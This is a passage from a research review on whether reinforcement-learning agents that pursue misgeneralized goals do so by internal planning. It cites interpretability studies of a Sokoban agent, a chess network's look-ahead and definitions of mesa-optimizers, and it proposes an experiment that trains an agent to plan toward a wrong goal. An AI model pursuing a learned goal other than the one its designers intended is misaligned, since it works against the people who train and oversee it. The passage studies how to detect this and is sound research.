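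Training therefore seems to have reinforced circling because it gives the network time to compute. But extra time helps any gradual computation, so circling doesn't show whether the network compares several plans or improves one.

### How the network builds a route

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the computation through the network's weights. Much of their account concerns kernels, the small grids of weights through which a channel at one moment affects the channels at the next.

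The network has 96 channels across its three layers. In 59 of them, called path channels, high activity at a square represents a future move from that square. In a "box right" channel, for example, high activity means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions at different times.

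It builds a route as follows:

1. Kernels that read the image start short pieces of route at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They usually continue in a straight line. Weaker kernels allow turns, which take over when the straight line can go no further.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which stop the route.
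4. The same extending kernels spread these negative numbers back along the route and weaken it.
5. Where two directions compete at one square, each channel suppresses the others until one is left.

The second step encodes the fact that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this a transition model, meaning a model of how actions change the board. The later conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, more cautiously describes the kernels as part of a transition model.

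A small calculation shows how the fifth step can settle a close contest. Suppose that "down" has activity d at a square and "right" has activity r, and that each update strengthens a channel by its own activity and weakens it by the other's:

$$d' = 1.2\,d - 0.5\,r, \qquad r' = 1.2\,r - 0.5\,d$$

The weights here are invented. If d starts at 0.6 and r at 0.5, three updates take them to about 0.43 and −0.06. The gap between them grows by a factor of 1.7 with each update, so a slight initial advantage is enough to eliminate the other direction. In the real network, on a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were visible at first and then one faded. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues deleted the kernels through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

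They tested the fourth step in a large level with a dead end. A route growing backward from the target continued straight at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activity then spread back toward the junction, the first branch weakened, and the network completed a route along the other branch. When they forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall.

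They repeated this kind of edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had suddenly weakened after a neighbouring square turned negative. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in those channels, such as competition between directions. This is much stronger evidence than the examples from Bush and colleagues that the network evaluates routes, because they identified what weakens a bad route and showed that the route survives without it.

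The path channels also hold most of the information the network needs from earlier steps. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues removed the information carried over in these 59 channels, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Removing it from the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5%, while removing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

These findings supply most of what was missing in 2024. The network represents competing routes at the same time, weakens the ones that run into obstacles and keeps the strongest. This meets the group's own definition of search if the strength of a route's activity counts as a measure of its value. The 2024 probe may have failed because the network doesn't keep a separate score for each plan and instead uses the activity that represents a route as its score.

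The search is also unusual because the network handles each box separately, whereas a textbook algorithm would represent the whole board after each move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels, and they can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change its plan.

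The group also found path channels and extending kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the main features are not an accident of one training run. Most of the four also had the pattern of mutual suppression. However, all five networks have the same design and play the same game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan and in a feedforward Sokoban network, but nobody has traced the circuits of either in comparable detail. The work on Sokoban also comes from a small circle of researchers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-wrote the study by Bush and colleagues and both studies led by Taufeeque.

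### What the search optimizes

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a mesa-optimizer, which under the 2019 definition must search and must explicitly represent its objective. The evidence for search is now good, but the evidence for an explicit objective is less clear. Some channels mark the targets, and the network builds routes backward from them, so it does represent what the boxes should reach. But it has no separate function that scores outcomes. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, list "sort of a value function" among the things they identified. Whether the objective is represented explicitly enough depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

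The objective the researchers found also differs slightly from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so it should prefer short routes. To test whether the network evaluates length, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into its memory. When finished, one would be 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route, because the activity representing that route was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter.

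So the network picks whichever route connects first, or the most strongly connected one if routes connect at the same time. In normal play, routes start from nothing and grow one square at a time, so the first to connect is usually also the shortest. Connecting first is a proxy for being short, and this proxy no longer matched the reward once the researchers edited the memory.

This is the closest thing to a misaligned objective reported in these agents, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the difference benign. It falls well short of goal misgeneralization because the divergence appeared in an edited memory, not in a new environment, and the box still went to a target. The preference might also be better described as a shortcut in the search than as the search's goal.

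The same proxy might also be visible in ordinary levels. Routes spread more strongly along straight stretches than around turns, so the agent might sometimes choose a long route with few turns over a shorter one with many. Even then, it would still do what its designers wanted, but more slowly.

### A planner with the wrong goal

The Sokoban results refute one argument for claim B, which is that a model-free agent cannot plan. They don't show that the agents in the well-known cases of goal misgeneralization planned. A Sokoban agent that both plans and misgeneralizes its goal would connect the two literatures. Nobody appears to have demonstrated one, although an obscure example would be easy to miss.

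These agents' known failures in unfamiliar levels are mostly losses of capability. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested their network on long zigzag corridors. It solved those up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones. The later study found that the activity representing a route fades with distance, so in very large levels the two halves of the route never meet. The network was already trying to get the box to the target, and strengthening certain weights by 20% let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25.

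FAR.AI is clearly interested in the missing case. Its account of the 2024 work, also called *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), presents the work as a step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals and changing them. The later slides still list reliably identifying a network's "true goal" as a research objective.

An experiment could follow the pattern of CoinRun. The agent trained by Bush and colleagues receives seven numbers describing each square, and an eighth could indicate a marker, such as a coloured border. In training, every target and no other square would have a marker, so pushing boxes onto targets and pushing them onto marked squares would earn the same reward. In the test levels, the markers would be on different squares from the targets, and the agent would need foresight to get the boxes onto either set.

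Some networks would probably learn to use the targets, some the markers and some a mixture. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone could change which feature an agent preferred, so researchers should train many networks. A marker also seems better than a fixed region of the board, because a DRC layer applies the same computation at every square, which should make something on the square itself easier to detect.

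The first step would be to test the network's behaviour. A network that had misgeneralized its goal should fill the marked squares about as often as an ordinary agent fills the targets in equally hard levels. If it pushed two boxes towards markers and trapped the others, that would look more like a loss of capability.

The researchers would then have to show that the same network plans routes to the markers. Before the first push, its path channels should contain routes that end on marked squares. These routes should become more accurate with extra ticks, and blocked ones should weaken as they do in the ordinary network. Editing a route should make the network push the box along the new one. Removing the representation of one marker from the activations should make the network plan for a different square before any box has moved.

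If the circuit-level account also holds for the new networks, their weights would provide a further check. The kernels that start routes at targets in the existing networks should start them at markers in the new ones. Researchers could then identify where the wrong goal enters the search, which nobody has done for any agent known to misgeneralize.

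## How much planning fits in one pass through a network

Unlike the Sokoban agent, the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have no memory. They have to choose each move from a single image, in one pass through the network, and can't carry any computation over to the next step.

The Maze agent has 15 convolutional layers, more than the nine that the Sokoban network performs in sequence before each move. The more important difference is that a feedforward network like the Maze agent's can't continue an unfinished computation or run the same layer twice. NicholasKees and janus (2022) discuss these limits in *Searching for Search* for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and think that many of their arguments apply to other designs. In one pass, a transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. If a search needs the same operation several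 times, training also has to produce a separate copy of it for each layer that performs it. They give these limits as reasons to doubt that one pass contains a search, but the limits don't rule it out.

### A feedforward Sokoban player

Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with no memory. Its network has 24 blocks of two convolutional layers each, and each block adds its output to its input. The network keeps the full 8 × 8 board throughout. They trained it the same way as their main agent, with 250 million steps of model-free reinforcement learning.

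Bush and colleagues could again use probes to predict future moves from the activations at individual squares. Predictions of where the boxes would go improved until about block 10, and predictions of the agent's own steps improved until about block 16. They suggest that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then which steps the agent must take to move them. If the network's kernels cover 3 × 3 squares, as the recurrent agent's do, information could cross the whole board within four blocks. The improvement after that therefore probably comes from further computation, and not just from information arriving from distant squares.

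Bush and colleagues drew the network's plans in four levels. By the tenth block, the network had a successful plan in two levels and a flawed one in the other two. They could also redirect the agent by editing its plan, but only after multiplying the probe's pattern by four. The edits worked very well in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. They suggest that the network drafts a plan early and then refines it. Such a large edit might instead make the short route look blocked to the agent, in which case it would take the long route whether or not it had a plan.

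They call this evidence preliminary, and nobody has traced this network's circuits as Taufeeque and colleagues did for the recurrent one. The network is still the closest available comparison for the misgeneralizing agents because it is both feedforward and model-free. But it has 48 convolutional layers for a board of 64 squares, while the Maze agent has 15 for a grid of 625.

### Looking ahead in chess

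The most detailed evidence of look-ahead in a single pass comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that searches through possible games before it moves. They removed the search and kept only the policy network, a 15-layer transformer that picks a move given a single board position. This network alone is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

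In one of the puzzles, white moves a knight to g6, black has to capture it with a pawn, and white then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight's move is good only because of the rook's move two turns later. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should therefore affect whether it chooses the knight's move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle's board that altered the network's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker version of the network. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered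 square, the most sensitive one produced an average drop of only 0.55 (from 50% to 37%).

The network's attention heads, which copy information between squares, also seem to take part. One head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Deleting this one link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that the network computes what the piece would do after landing there.

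A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. These results come from positions chosen to require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those the weaker network could solve and those the strong one got wrong, and kept 22,500. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines, which they would call search.

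Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move keeps only some residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead fails or works normally but is overridden. Its subtitle states the conclusion, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". A network can therefore look ahead and still choose a move based on learned priors. If researchers found look-ahead in the CoinRun actor, they would also have to show that it caused the agent to go past the coin.

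Unlike the misgeneralizing agents, the chess network learned through supervised training on the results of an earlier model's tree searches. This makes it close to the imitator of a planning algorithm that Guez and colleagues imagined. An agent trained with PPO gets only rewards. Attention also lets the chess network move information between any two squares in one layer, whereas a convolutional layer only combines neighbouring positions. The chess results show that one pass can include look-ahead, but they are weak evidence that reward alone would produce it in a convolutional network.

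### Finding a route with convolutions

Finding a route is unusually easy in a maze without loops, because exactly one direct route connects any two squares. At each junction, the agent only has to identify the one branch that leads to the target, without comparing the lengths of different routes.

A convolutional layer can help by spreading a signal from the target. Let r(c) be the strength of the signal at square c, starting at 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere. Let w(c) be 1 if the square is a wall or the agent is standing on it, and 0 otherwise. Each layer then computes

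$$r_{k+1}(c) = \max\Big(0,\; r_k(c) + \sum_{n \in N(c)} r_k(n) - M\,w(c)\Big)$$

where N(c) contains the four neighbours of c, and M is larger than any sum that can occur. An open square becomes positive one layer after any of its neighbours does, while walls stay at zero. A 3 × 3 kernel covers all the squares in this formula, and taking the larger of zero and a sum is a standard operation in these networks.

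Suppose the agent is at a fork, with the target four steps to the left and a dead end five squares long to the right. After three layers, the signal reaches the square on the agent's left. It never reaches the square on the right, because the agent's own square blocks the only route. So the agent should move towards the neighbouring square with a positive signal.

A network can also get the same answer by filling in dead ends. Each layer turns open squares with walls on three sides into walls, except for the agent's square and the target. In the example, five layers would fill the branch on the right and leave only the left open. If the target were 60 steps away instead of four, filling would still take five layers, but the spreading signal would need 59. Filling can also take more layers than spreading, since a wrong branch may contain most of the maze.

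Training can produce something like this. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a convolutional network that learned to mark the route between two points in 9 × 9 mazes. Its author ran it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted the output after each round of computation. Negative values appeared to spread from the dead ends and positive values from the two endpoints, and the filling paused at each junction until all but one of the passages had filled. The author inferred this from pictures of a single maze. The network also had two advantages over the Maze agent, since it could repeat the same layers for as many rounds as it needed and was shown the correct routes in training.

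### Fifteen layers and a winding path

Mini and colleagues describe the Maze agent's design in enough detail for a rough estimate of how far a signal can travel. The agent sees the maze, up to 25 × 25 squares, as an image of 64 × 64 pixels, which the network has reduced to a 16 × 16 grid about halfway through. The estimate assumes the usual version of this design, with three blocks of five 3 × 3 convolutional layers and the grid's width and height halving after the first layer of each block.

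| Grid | Convolutional layers | Maze squares per grid position, in each direction | Distance a signal can travel, in maze squares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 × 64 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 32 × 32 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 5 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Total | 15 | | 24.6 |

The halving steps would add nearly three squares to a signal's range if they also combine neighbouring positions. A signal can move horizontally and vertically at the same time, so information from the top-right corner can only just reach the bottom-left corner, where the agent starts.

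Following a corridor is harder than crossing the image in a straight line. Only the first six layers use a grid finer than the maze, and they can carry a signal only about four squares. In the last four layers, each position covers a patch of nearly ten squares, including walls. To follow a corridor there, the network would first have to work out which sides of each patch connect and record this in its channels. It could then move a signal across a whole patch in one layer.

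The routes are also long. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* notes that, with rows and columns numbered from zero, the maze generator always leaves squares with two even coordinates open and always makes squares with two odd coordinates walls. The largest maze therefore has 13 × 13 = 169 squares that are always open. Connecting them all without a loop takes 168 more, which gives 337 open squares. The route from the start to the top-right corner takes at least 48 steps, and would take 336 if the maze were one long corridor.

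A staircase-shaped route might just fit within the network's range, because the coarser layers can move a signal diagonally, but a route that doubled back several times would not. The network could extend its range by spreading signals from both the agent and the target until they met, as the Sokoban network does. Its fully connected layers could then read the result from anywhere on the grid. But the same post found that the channels for "go up" and "go right" in the last convolutional layer had high values only around the mouse. At least in those channels, the result has to reach the agent's position, so the limit of about 25 squares applies.

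However, the agent doesn't need a full route, because it recomputes its choice at every step and only has to find the next move. That move is easy to find in a corridor, and near the target one pass may be enough to compute the whole remaining route. Further away, the agent could rule out the short dead ends around it and otherwise head up and right.

This shortcut would fail in long dead ends. Suppose the agent can fill dead ends up to five squares long, and it enters one that is 15 squares long and leads towards the corner. It keeps going until only five squares remain ahead, recognizes the dead end and takes a step back. Now there are six squares ahead, so the passage looks open again and the agent returns. Without memory, it would go back and forth until a randomly chosen action broke the pattern. The post mentions that the real agent does get stuck in an unexpected part of the maze,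 but only very rarely. If it uses this shortcut, either its range is considerably longer than five squares or such dead ends are uncommon.

The agent also does worse in larger mazes. With cheese in the bottom-right corner, it succeeded in 40% of 15 × 15 mazes but reportedly succeeded extremely rarely in 25 × 25 mazes. A limited range would explain this. So would the agent's attraction to the top-right corner, because the cheese is further from that corner in a larger maze.

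The Heist agent gets around mazes with five convolutional layers, which suggests that a network needs few layers to do so. A long chain of route-finding steps therefore looks less necessary, though the fully connected layers may do some of the route-finding. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that this small network learned successfully only with an unlimited supply of new levels, whereas the full-size design can learn from a limited set.

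### Rules that need no route

A bias towards the top right is the alternative to route-finding that needs the least computation, and it would often pick the correct branch. But on its own it fails wherever the route first leads left or down, and the agent handled at least one such fork correctly in Trim and Grayston's maze. A bias can therefore be part of the explanation, but the agent must also respond to the walls.

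The Maze agent is unlikely to be solving mazes by following a wall. In a maze without loops, a person who keeps one hand on the right-hand wall will eventually reach every open square, including the target. This method requires knowing which way one is facing, but the agent's actions are up, down, left, right and do nothing. In a horizontal corridor, a wall-follower that came from the left should continue right, and one that came from the right should continue left. An agent without memory sees the same image in both cases, so its move probabilities must be the same in both. The picture of the mouse might reveal its heading if it turned with each move, but in the largest mazes a square is less than three pixels wide, so the heading would be hard to make out.

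More plausibly, the network stores local patterns. It could learn that a certain arrangement of walls means "go up" without working out where each branch leads. The maze generator's regularities make this easier, because the agent faces a real choice only on squares whose coordinates are both even. In a 5 × 5 window around such a square, only 12 squares can be either open or wall, so there are at most 2¹² = 4,096 layouts. A network could learn a good response to most of them.

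Larger windows quickly have too many layouts to store. A 9 × 9 window has 40 variable squares and up to 2⁴⁰ layouts, or about a trillion. The rule against loops excludes many of them, but the rest still far outnumber the 200 million steps of training. To choose well over longer distances, the network needs either a step it can repeat, such as filling dead ends, or a rough guess that is usually right. It most likely combines stored patterns near the agent, a bias towards the corner and perhaps a few steps of spreading or filling. All of this would fit in 15 layers.

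### When a spreading signal is a search

Whether spreading a signal counts as search depends on how we read the 2019 definition. On one reading, the network searches over moves, because at a junction the signal scores each possible move by whether it leads to the target. An image classifier also scores options, but its scores don't depend on where each option would lead.

A stricter reader could object that this isn't search, since the network never forms a complete route and evaluates it. Filling dead ends fits that definition even less, because it removes squares until only one route is left. NicholasKees and janus think a search can take this form. They point out that it may work with constraints on the solution instead of complete solutions, so a test that looks only for candidate solutions could miss it. The post on dead ends similarly calls its network "technically a learned optimizer",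 because it can connect any two points, but adds that the network's range of possible goals is very limited.

The stored patterns and the bias don't qualify on either reading, since they don't evaluate where the moves lead. A network that filled in only the nearest dead ends would be a borderline case, because it would reject some moves for their consequences and choose among the others by habit.

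The objective also has to be explicit. NicholasKees and janus argue that a general-purpose search must take its target as an input, so that the same machinery can work with a different target. The cheese comes close to meeting this condition, because editing one activation in channel 55 can send the agent somewhere else. The corner may not meet it, because in the networks trained with cheese always in the corner, the target never moved. Their weights could therefore contain a route-finder that works for that one destination without marking it as a target. Even in the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the agent's tendency to go to the corner was harder to control than its tendency to go to the cheese. They could strengthen the corner tendency by adding a vector to the agent's activations, but subtracting the vector didn't weaken it.

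A Maze agent could therefore use the layout of the walls to work out its next move towards the corner and still not be a mesa-optimizer, if nothing in the network represents the corner as its objective. To check for such a representation, researchers would have to find whatever in the network makes the computation start at the corner, then test whether moving that starting point makes the agent find its way somewhere else.

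## The cases compared: which tests could have found planning

Claim B is that the well-known agents pursued the wrong goals without internal search. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization can't settle this, because it uses only the paths an agent takes. It compares how well two explanations fit those paths: that the agent pursues some goal, or that it is a "device" with a fixed set of responses.

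### Scoring a path

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed this comparison. They give the two explanations equal odds in advance and then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Here τ is the path, p_agt its probability averaged over possible goals, and p_dev its probability averaged over possible devices.

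Langosco and colleagues applied the calculation to four kinds of path in a 20 × 20 grid. The two middle columns below give negative log probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | Goal-seeking agents | Devices | Probability of an agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the training position, with the goal elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
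| Mostly random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing path leads to the goal's old position. Its two scores differ by 15.9, so the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. The probability of an agent is 1/(1 + e^−15.9), which is almost exactly 1. For the random path, the scores differ by 3 in the other direction, so the probability is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. The published figure is slightly higher, probably because of rounding, since a difference of 2.6 would give about 0.07.

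Neither explanation fits the random path. Fifty random steps in four directions have a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, or a score of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, so the devices do about as well as guessing. A low probability of an agent may therefore mean only that the path is disorderly. Orseau and colleagues also tested a path that does look like a reflex, turning at every wall, and it scored 20.1 for devices and 45.6 for agents.

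No trained network produced these scripted paths. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible odds for the possible goals are hard to choose. They judged the CoinRun, Maze and keys-and-chests agents by their behavior.

Even an exact calculation would not show how an agent chose its path. Suppose the devices could see which square they were on, so that one of them could be a look-up table with a move written down for every square. This device takes the shortest path to some square, in 20 steps. Averaged over all possible tables, each step has a probability of 1/4, so the path scores 20 × ln 4 = 27.7. The goal-seeking explanation scores at most 22.9:

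- 6.0 for picking out one of 400 squares as the goal
- 3.0 for not knowing in advance how often the agent makes mistakes
- up to 13.9 if two moves are equally good at every step

The calculation would give a probability above 99% that this is an agent, although it only looks up moves in a table.

Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that a system may strongly invite the intentional stance "even if it is entirely reactive", and give the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as an example. Describing the network as wanting to win is much simpler than listing its weights. They seem to call it reactive because it can play without AlphaGo's separate tree search. But Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead inside a chess network running without its tree search, so a network that looks reactive from its design may not be.

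The result also depends on which goals the calculation allows. One of Orseau and colleagues' paths went part of the way to a magenta balloon, then turned towards a green one. When each agent could have only one goal, the path scored 92.1 as an agent's and 64.5 as a device's. Lower scores mean a better fit, so it looked like a device's path. When agents could switch goals, the agent score fell to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching in their gridworld test, so an agent that collects one key after another could fail it unless the possible goals included collecting several keys.

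Shah and colleagues avoid the calculation without assuming any internal structure. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. A goal has misgeneralized if, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues don't require the system to be capable of the intended task.

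In one of their examples, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables for the model to ask about. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The model can do the sum, and its behaviour is consistent with the goal of asking at least one question, so the failure fits the definition of goal misgeneralization whether or not the model planned its question.

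### Tests that could reveal a planner

Evidence about planning has to come from tests in which a planner and a set of learned responses should behave differently.

One such test is to give the agent more time to compute. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps of computation raised their network's success rate by 4.7%, and that the extra steps helped more in levels with longer solutions. Without the extra steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in some levels. Researchers can't run this test on a feedforward network, which computes the same output each time it receives the same image. They could run it on Shah and colleagues' version of the CoinRun agent, which has a memory, but nobody seems to have done so.

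Researchers can also train probes to predict future moves, but they need a baseline for comparison. In CoinRun, "right" would be a good guess for almost any future move, so a probe could score well without finding a plan. Bush and colleagues compared probes on their Sokoban agent's activations with probes on the board itself. Even a probe given only one square of the board had an F1 score of 0.96 for "no box will leave this square again", where 1 is perfect. For "a box will leave this square upwards", that probe scored 0, a probe given nine squares scored 0.40, and a probe on the agent's activations at a single square scored 0.91.

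Editing an agent's route is a more informative test for planning than editing its target. When Mini and colleagues edited the Maze network's record of the cheese, the agent often went somewhere else, but an agent relying on learned responses would have done so too. Bush and colleagues edited only the record of which way to go, leaving the boxes, targets and walls unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on their network, it usually formed and followed a better one.

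But a high success rate for edits is not enough to show planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares edits to different groups of channels in the Sokoban network. The most successful edits, at 99.7% and 98.9%, were to channels that hold only the agent's next move. Edits to the channels for the boxes' future paths worked 86.3% of the time, and edits to the channels for the agent's own path worked 53.2% of the time. Any agent has to represent its next move somewhere, so controlling that move through edits is not evidence of a plan. The same applies to the Maze channels for "go up" and "go right".

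Changing the walls is another useful test. If a new wall blocks a route far from the agent, a planner may need to change its first move, while a rule that depends only on nearby walls will produce the same move. Bush and colleagues show examples of their agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. The results of changing a game's rules are harder to interpret, because a planner that still predicts by the old rules will also make mistakes.

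### Which agents have faced these tests

In the table, "none found" means that nobody seems to have published a result.

| Agent | Extra computation | Probes for future moves | Edits to a route | Changed walls or rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Impossible without memory; none found for the version with memory | None found | None found | Ran through a permeable end wall 114 times out of 114 |
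| Maze | Impossible | None found | Target edits only, which often redirected the agent | Changing one wall altered a channel that favours going up |
| Keys and chests | Impossible | None found | None found | None found |
| Heist | Impossible | Current target and current move only | Edits to a map of places to visit redirected the agent | None found |
| Sokoban, with memory | Solved more levels | Far better than the baseline | Sent the agent or a box the long way round | Examples of planning as walls changed |
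| Sokoban, feedforward | Impossible | Improved through the early and middle layers | Redirected the agent, after researchers enlarged the edits | None found |

The rows are mostly empty for the agents that misgeneralize and fuller for agents that aren't known to. This is partly because researchers chose Sokoban to study planning and the other games to study wrong goals. The result in the last row doesn't depend on a single network, because Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan that affects behaviour in a feedforward Sokoban player.

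Claim B is therefore unproven for every misgeneralizing agent in the table. It is most plausible for the CoinRun agent, because simple rules about distance could explain its jumps and the permeable wall counts against a planner that aims for what the critic values. It is less certain for the Maze agent, which has to account for walls to navigate. The keys-and-chests agent's attempts to collect icons count against a planner that predicts accurately, but nobody has provided evidence from inside its network. Nobody has shown that any of these agents plans either, so B remains the default assumption.

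### How a test can miss a planner

A rough calculation shows how much the quality of a test matters. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that an agent plans, and we have a test that never reports planning where there is none. If the test detects 20% of planners, a negative result leaves the chance at

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 0.26$$

so we have learned very little. If it detects 90% of them, the chance falls to 0.04.

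In their work on Sokoban, Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict which move their agent would make up to ten steps later, which may be the most obvious way to look for a plan. These probes read a whole layer at once and had 64 times as many weights as the successful probes, but they beat their baseline only narrowly. The agent's plan is organized by square rather than by time step, so someone who had tried only these probes might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

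Edits can also fail to detect a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict which box the network would push next (F1 score 0.74) and which target it would fill next (0.54), but edits based on these probes had the intended effect only about 5% of the time. Edits based on the directions of boxes worked about half the time in the same network. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw effects in difficult levels only after using a more precise editing method than Bush and colleagues had.

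NicholasKees and janus point out that, in general, a linear probe can detect whether a network proposes candidate solutions only if the network represents them in a format the probe can read. They expect efficient searchers to be especially hard to detect, because such networks may use compressed descriptions of the problem. Chess masters, for example, remember familiar groups of pieces as single units. The more a network compresses its descriptions, the harder they are to distinguish from noise.

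The Sokoban probes can't be used on the Maze network without changes. They rely on each square of the board having its own position in the network, whereas each position in the Maze network's last four convolutional layers covers nearly ten squares. A negative result in the Maze network would be more convincing if researchers first trained a network of the same design to output whole routes and checked that their probes could find those routes in its earlier layers.

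### Planning without an explicit objective

A positive result might not show that an agent is a mesa-optimizer, because an agent can meet Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning without explicitly representing an objective. They argue that their definition of planning is close to those in classical AI and neuroscience, but none of the conditions concerns where the agent stores the standard it uses to evaluate plans.

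A Maze network could extend several routes at once, drop any that hit a wall and follow the first to reach the top-right corner. Such a network would be planning, but if it could find routes only to that corner, it might have no objective separate from its search.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) has a looser definition. A policy plans towards "internally-represented goals" if it regularly chooses what to do by predicting which behaviour will bring about the outcomes it favours. The imagined network would meet this condition, with reaching the corner as its favoured outcome. Despite the word "represented", the definition doesn't require a stored objective. An experiment could therefore show that an agent plans towards a goal in this sense without settling whether it is a mesa-optimizer.

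### What counts as search

The other half of the 2019 definition, search, is also disputed. NicholasKees and janus write that we don't even know what "search" is. Most people would agree that A* is a search algorithm, but they disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, count as search.

Under the broadest definition of search, choosing the highest-scoring output already counts. Demski's *Selection vs Control* gives this some support. It describes an extreme case in which options are so easy to evaluate that a process can check them all and output the best. It also treats a filter, which accepts or rejects each item in a single pass, as the most basic kind of selection. A network that scores four moves and picks the highest-scoring one looks much like these limiting cases.

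However, its scores may not be evaluations. PPO makes a move more or less likely depending on how well things went, and the resulting score need not be a prediction of where the move leads. Some other agents estimate the future reward of each move and choose the move with the highest estimate. This is closer to search because the scores are predictions about outcomes. Such an agent might count as planning under the 2022 definition, although it may never compare two routes.

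The agent that Bush and colleagues trained gives another reason to reject the widest reading. During training, it sampled its moves from the probabilities its network computed. After training, it always took the most probable move. If taking the maximum were enough for search, the agent would have started searching when this setting changed, even though its weights stayed the same.

It may be more useful to ask when the selection happens. NicholasKees and janus suggest that narrowing 2ᴺ candidates down to one counts as N bits of optimization, and ask where those bits come from. Choosing one of four moves takes 2 bits, and choosing one sequence of 20 such moves takes 40. An agent with stored rules also ends up following one of the possible sequences, but training did the selecting in advance, whereas an agent that searches does some of it while it runs.

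A strict reading also has odd consequences. In a comment on *Selection vs Control*, a reader described a program that minimizes a function by algebra. Given x² − 6x + 10, it would set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and return x = 3. With an 8 in place of the 6, it would return 4. Its objective is explicit and easy to change, but it never tries a candidate, so on a strict reading it isn't an optimizer.

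Demski's example is a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world but steers by a formula. The missile has no goal in the 2019 sense, even though it represents its objective. He pointed out that trying to prevent mesa-optimizers by limiting the computation available for search might not stop such systems.

A co-author of the 2019 paper replied that they had concentrated on search because of an intuition that, on unfamiliar inputs, a searcher should still choose something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seemed more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and would have preferred a purely behavioural distinction, since behaviour does the damage, but the 2019 authors had not managed to find one. The co-author also said the vagueness of these concepts was their biggest worry about whether concerns over mesa-optimizers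 were legitimate.

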